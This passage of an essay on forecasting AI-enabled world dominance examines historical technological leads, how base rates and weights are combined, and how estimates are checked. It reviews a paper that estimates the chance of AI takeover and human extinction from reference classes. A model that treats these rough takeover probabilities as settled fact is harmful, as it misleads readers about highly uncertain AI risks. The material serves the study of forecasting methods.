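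Davidson's discussion of a single company shows roughly what a lead of months would require. Suppose a company has $1 trillion of factories and machines and nine months before rivals match its AI. To overtake the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double in about a year just after AI reaches human-level ability, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves itself far beyond that level. On these figures, a short lead would let the company overtake the rest of the world only if AI sped up physical production as well as research.

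### Leads that came to nothing

People remember Qin and Cortés because they won, so relying on well-known cases makes dominance look more common than it was. Suppose history had 40 large technological leads, and eight (20%) ended in dominance. A writer who knows all eight but only four of the other 32 will find dominance in 8 of 12 cases, or 67%.

Kokotajlo considers whether he chose his cases in this way. He replies that three such conquests from the same small region and period cannot be a coincidence, and he denies that many conquistadors failed while only a few succeeded. The first point is reasonable, but there were more failures than he acknowledges. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, four of whom survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile destroyed or drove out the Spanish settlements in most of their territory after 1598.

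A state can also fail to turn a lead into dominance because its government loses interest. Between 1405 and 1433, Ming China sent seven large fleets into the Indian Ocean, the first with about 27,000 men. A century later, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers there. The Ming government ended the voyages and never tried to control the ocean's trade in the way Portugal later did.

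The best protection against hindsight is to choose cases by a rule that ignores the outcome. One possible rule is to take famous military or space technologies since 1850 and measure the time until a rival great power matched the first one to have them:

| Technology | First | Matched by | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-going ironclad warship | France, 1859 | Britain, 1860 | 13 months |
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1908 | 25 months |
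| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 37 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |

Ships are dated by their launch. None of the five leads allowed a state to dominate the other great powers. With Jeffreys' prior, zero successes in five gives an estimate of 8%. Of the five main precedents, one (Qin) ended in control of the whole system, which gives 25%. Counting the Spanish conquests as a second success raises this to 42%.

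Someone who expects AI to improve itself could fairly object that a satellite does not help to design the next satellite. Among the five main precedents, the two leads that compounded strongly, those of Qin and Spain, ended in conquest, and the other three did not. But Qin and Spain compounded their leads largely by conquering, so the compounding that seems to explain their success was partly a result of it. A lead in AI would have to compound before any conquest, and none of the five leads clearly did that.

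## Combining the comparisons into one estimate, and checking someone else's

By this stage a forecaster has several base rates and can combine them into a single estimate by averaging the rates for different reference classes. Another way to get a single estimate is to split AI dominance into a chain of events, estimate the chance of each, and multiply.

### Averaging several reference classes

Suppose a forecaster has three classes, with invented rates of dominance per century. The rate is 30% for state systems of all kinds, 2% for the nuclear era, and 60% for cases with a very large gap in technology. The forecaster gives each class a weight for how well it fits the present, and the weights add up to 1. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give

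0.2 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%.

A second forecaster accepts all three rates but uses weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which give about 13%. The two forecasters agree on every historical fact, but their estimates differ by almost a factor of two because the weights don't come from any historical count. Moving 0.1 of weight from the nuclear class to the technology class adds 5.8 percentage points. A forecaster could get any answer from 2% to 60% by choosing the weights.

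The table changes one part of the first forecast at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Double the nuclear-era rate, to 4% | 26% |
| Halve the rate for all state systems, to 15% | 22% |
| Halve the rate for technology gaps, to 30% | 16% |
| Move 0.2 of weight from technology gaps to the nuclear era | 13% |
| Average the odds instead of the probabilities | 12% |

The last row converts each probability into odds (30% is 3 to 7) and takes their weighted geometric mean, which gives very low figures more influence than an ordinary average does. Some forecasters prefer this method for combining several people's opinions. But the ordinary average is correct if exactly one of the classes is the right guide and each weight is the probability that the present will behave like that class.

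Reading the weights as probabilities also exposes a weakness of the method, because the present could belong to both classes at once. States today have nuclear weapons and may soon have a very large gap in technology between them. The right figure is near 2% if rivals' arsenals stay secure, and perhaps near 60% if AI makes them useless. An average of 25% reflects uncertainty about which will happen, and the forecaster still has to say how probable each one is.

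A smaller problem is that the classes overlap, so one case can count twice. Qin's conquest is an example of a state system ending in dominance and, arguably, of a state having a large advantage. The rates must also cover the same length of time, because averaging a rate per century with a rate per system, when some systems lasted a thousand years, gives a number with no clear meaning.

### Splitting the event into steps

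To dominate the world through AI, a state must gain and keep a large lead, use that lead to overcome its rivals' ability to retaliate, and then use this advantage to dominate them. If the chances of these three steps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the chance of all three is 3%. If they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, it is 17.5%. None of the six numbers looks extreme, but the two results differ by a factor of almost six.

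History is most informative about the last step. One of Wilkinson's seven Near Eastern rises led to hegemony, which suggests a probability of about 2% to 50%. The figure of 0.5 is at the top of that range, and 0.7 is above it. With Jeffreys' prior, one in seven gives an estimate of 19%. Using that in place of 0.5 and 0.7 would lower the two products to about 1% and 5%.

A forecaster who uses 0.7 therefore needs a reason to expect a leader in AI to turn strength into control more reliably than Assyria did. One possible reason is that the leader's rivals would already have lost their means of retaliation. However, the American nuclear monopoly did not lead to dominance.

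The evidence for the first step is records of how long past technological leads lasted, but few of those leads compounded before any conquest. The evidence for the second is only four generations of weapons technology since 1945, which gave estimates of 10% or 30% depending on how one interprets the Cold War. A forecaster who uses 50% for the second step must expect AI to threaten arsenals more than any of those generations did.

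### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The second figure must be the chance that a state's lead overcomes retaliation *given* that the state has gained and kept that lead. People often estimate each step separately, which can give a very different answer.

Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that fast progress makes every step more likely:

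| Progress | Gains and keeps a lead | Overcomes retaliation | Uses the advantage | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 55% | 38% | 70% | 14.6% |
| Slow | 5% | 2% | 30% | 0.03% |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 50% | 7.3% |

The averages for the three steps are 30%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 3%. But the chance of all three is 7.3%, more than twice as high, because a state that gains a large lead has probably done so in the fast world, where the later steps are also more likely. Given such a lead, the chance of overcoming retaliation is 35%, and given both, the chance of using the advantage is 70%. Multiplying 30%, 35% and 70% gives the right answer.

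Dependence can also lower the combined estimate. If rivals sabotage any AI programme that seems to threaten their arsenals, most of the leads that last will be ones that do not threaten those arsenals.

Adding steps tends to lower the estimate. Three steps at 70% each give 34%, while six steps at 70% give 12%. If the six are the original three each split in two, each should have a chance of about 84%, but people rarely make that adjustment. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, a rival might collapse from within, as the Soviet Union did, without anyone overcoming its nuclear weapons. The chance of dominance by such routes has to be added.

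Listing separate causes produces the opposite error. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, recalls being asked for the chance of human extinction from various causes. He noticed his answers were going to add up to more than 100% and had to reduce them all.

### A published attempt

In 2023, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied reference classes to a related question. The paper won a second prize of $37,500 in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the chance that AI with superhuman general ability would cause human extinction by 2070, and the share of humanity's resources that it would control. These are his weighted arithmetic means for a period of fifty years:

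| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| New species much more capable than existing ones | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening or important | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |

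Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. His estimates for the share of resources ranged from 5% to 60%. He concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most of the classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50%. He was surprised that the figures for control were so much higher than those for extinction.

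The type of average matters even more here than in the invented example. His overall estimate of the chance of extinction is about 4% with the arithmetic mean and about 0.03% with the geometric mean, which is more than 100 times smaller. The geometric mean is so low because classes like asteroids have tiny rates.

The definition of a class can matter as much. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached their territory. If humans are the only species in the class, the rate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. Spreading the human figure over all eight species of great ape gives about 6%, and over some 450 species of primate, 0.1%. Similarly, a count of past bids for dominance depends on which states one thinks could have made one.

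For past inventions, he uses the same Jeffreys prior as the earlier calculations for state systems. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends only on how many inventions he counts as having once seemed threatening. If he counts about seven, the estimate is 6.3%, and if he counts about eighty, it is 0.6%.

Comparing cases within a class may be more useful than averaging them. Freitas-Groff reports that 62–80% of very large animals died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. He infers that sudden arrival made extinction four to six times as likely, though other differences between the continents may explain part of the gap. A forecaster would want a similar comparison between sudden and gradual leads in technology.

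His treatment of AI accidents shows how much assuming independence can distort an estimate. Only about 0.03% of the AI companies since 1982 had a reported "critical" incident. If history ran again and the companies' risks were independent, the chance of at least one such incident would be 99%. His estimated chance of extinction was also one or two orders of magnitude higher when he treated every company, patent or publication as a separate risk than when he treated superhuman AI as a single risk. He calls the independence assumption an unrealistic simplification.

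At least one of the published averages seems to be a mistake. He lists seven fifty-year estimates for AI's share of the economy, ranging from 52% to 69%, but gives their weighted arithmetic mean as 30.5%. No set of weights that add up to 1 could produce that mean. Correcting the mistake would raise his overall average for control of resources.

Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and asks people not to treat the numbers as final. He chose the weights by intuition, giving the most to new species and the next most to known threats to humanity, and he invites others to change them in his spreadsheet. He considers the record of AI accidents uninformative about extinction, since few of them had killed anyone and none of the distributions he fitted to the deaths passed a statistical test.

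His figures concern AI taking control from humans, not one state using AI to control the others. A share of resources is also not a probability of dominance, since an AI system could run 20% of the economy without dominating anyone. The paper predates current AI systems, and some of its estimates of automation date from 2017. Its method is still useful for forecasting dominance because it shows which classes produce high figures and which produce low ones.

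### What forecasting tournaments showed

The main evidence for using reference classes in politics comes from forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues tested a course of less than an hour that taught volunteers to use base rates, among other things. They assigned people to the course at random and scored forecasts by the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. The course improved these scores by about 6% to 11%.

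In the final year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters which of the course's ten principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes had a statistically significant association with better accuracy. But the forecasters chose when to use them, and Kokotajlo suggests that questions with a good comparison class may have been easier.

Those questions were also very different from the question of AI dominance. Most concerned events less than a year ahead, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. In a companion page to Kokotajlo's article, AI Impacts ranked fifteen things associated with good forecasting by importance and confidence. A good record in the same field came first, the use of reference classes twelfth, and splitting a question into parts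 thirteenth.

Tetlock, like Kahneman and Tversky, recommends starting from base rates and adjusting them cautiously for the details of the case. The best forecasters in the tournaments, whom he calls superforecasters, often split a question into parts, looked for a base rate for each, and combined several classes and models at the end. They therefore used both procedures described above. But their scores showed them when they had combined the evidence badly, and nobody will receive such scores for forecasts of AI dominance.

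Reference classes can be useful even when people disagree about which to use. Chang and colleagues give the example of American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. About 4% of countries had or probably had nuclear weapons. Including chemical and biological weapons raised the share to 13%, and restricting the class to the Middle East raised it to 17%. Policymakers took the intelligence to mean that Iraq certainly had such weapons, and it turned out to have none. Analysts had evidence about Iraq itself, so they did not have to accept 17%, but they should have checked that evidence because all three figures were so far from certainty.

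For AI dominance, the base rates differ much more between reference classes. If defensible base rates run from 2% to 60%, they give no reason to doubt a forecast of 10% or 40%. They would still be a reason to doubt a forecast of 95%, unless it came with a strong argument for departing from them.

### Whether people just pick the class that suits them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, calls such disputes "reference class tennis". Each side insists on its own class because the two sides have different intuitions about which similarities matter. He thinks people then have to examine the causes that determine which similarities are relevant. For AI dominance, that means asking questions that can't be answered by counting past systems, such as whether AI could find submarines or how quickly rivals could copy it.

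Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not damning. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread between them helps show what range is reasonable. He also thinks forecasters should use reference classes to start a discussion, not to end it. This is a good argument for reporting a range, but a weak argument for reporting a single average, because the average hides the disagreement in the weights.

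In 2019 Kokotajlo recommended using the outside view much more than comes naturally, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he proposed that people stop using the phrase. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people were trusting the other methods because of the good record of reference classes, without enough evidence for the methods themselves.

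He still recommends reference classes, and asks people to name whichever method they are using. But he objects to mixing several methods with weights chosen by intuition, and says that Tetlock doesn't advise this and the tournaments don't support it. This criticism applies to the 25% and 13% above. The Good Judgment Project also weighted its volunteers' forecasts when combining them, but it gave more weight to people with good track records, and no class of state systems has a track record at predicting the effects of AI.

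One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that misuse of a term is a poor reason to abandon it. Another commenter thought that "outside" and "inside" still mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. The label matters little here, as long as a forecaster who claims to take the outside view can list the cases they used.

Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Wilkinson's codings are a reference class, because he coded every date in the series regardless of outcome. Qin, Cortés and the American nuclear monopoly are closer to analogies, even when someone expresses them as a fraction.

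*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 analogies for AI. In 2024, one critic argued that most analogies in debates about AI risk are misleading because people select them for the picture they evoke. Some compare training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and attack its owner when grown. The critic asked why they don't choose a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a well-treated AI *could* turn on people but gives no reason to think it probably will. The critic wanted to replace most analogies with detailed arguments about how AI works.

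One reply was that forecasters can hardly avoid comparisons, and that reference classes are at least more systematic. Someone who must count every case that fits a rule has less freedom than someone who picks one vivid case, but still chooses the rule and the weights. The reply therefore recommended trying a range of classes and checking how much the answer changes. Even the critic accepted using comparisons to establish a base rate, provided that people search for all the relevant cases and do not favour those that suit them.

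### A checklist for a published figure

Suppose someone writes that, judging by history, there is a 40% chance that one state will dominate the world through AI. These checks help to establish what the number means and how far to trust it:

1. **Outcome.** Find out whether "dominate" means unipolarity, hegemony or empire. If the list of successes includes the United States after 1991, the author has counted unipolarity, and the figure is too high for AI dominance.
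2. **Unit.** Ask what the 40% is a percentage *of*. If it is 40% of state systems, it covers their whole lifetimes and cannot serve as the chance for this century. If it is 40% of bids, the author also needs to estimate how many bids there will be.
3. **Time horizon.** Look for an end date. At a constant rate, 40% per century is only about 5% per decade. A forecast with no end date can never turn out to be too high.
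4. **Cases left out.** Look for the rule that decided which cases to include, and then for failures that fit it. A list of conquerors with Cortés but not Narváez probably came from the author's memory.
5. **Dependence.** Check how many independent cases the author claims. If any two systems have a correlation of 0.1, 24 of them are worth about seven, so a narrow range around the 40% would be unjustified.
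6. **Nuclear assumption.** See whether the author says what happens to rivals' arsenals. A rate from before 1945 applies only if AI makes them vulnerable or irrelevant. If the chance of that is 20% and dominance is otherwise impossible, 40% becomes 8%.
7. **Weights.** If the figure combines several classes, the author should give the weights and explain them, preferably having chosen them before calculating the result. If it is a product of steps, each step should be conditional on the earlier ones.
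8. **Sensitivity to each choice.** Change one choice at a time, within the limits of what a reasonable person might believe, and recalculate. If the nuclear assumption moves the answer from 40% to 8% and nothing else moves it by more than a few points, further research on ancient empires will not settle the disagreement.
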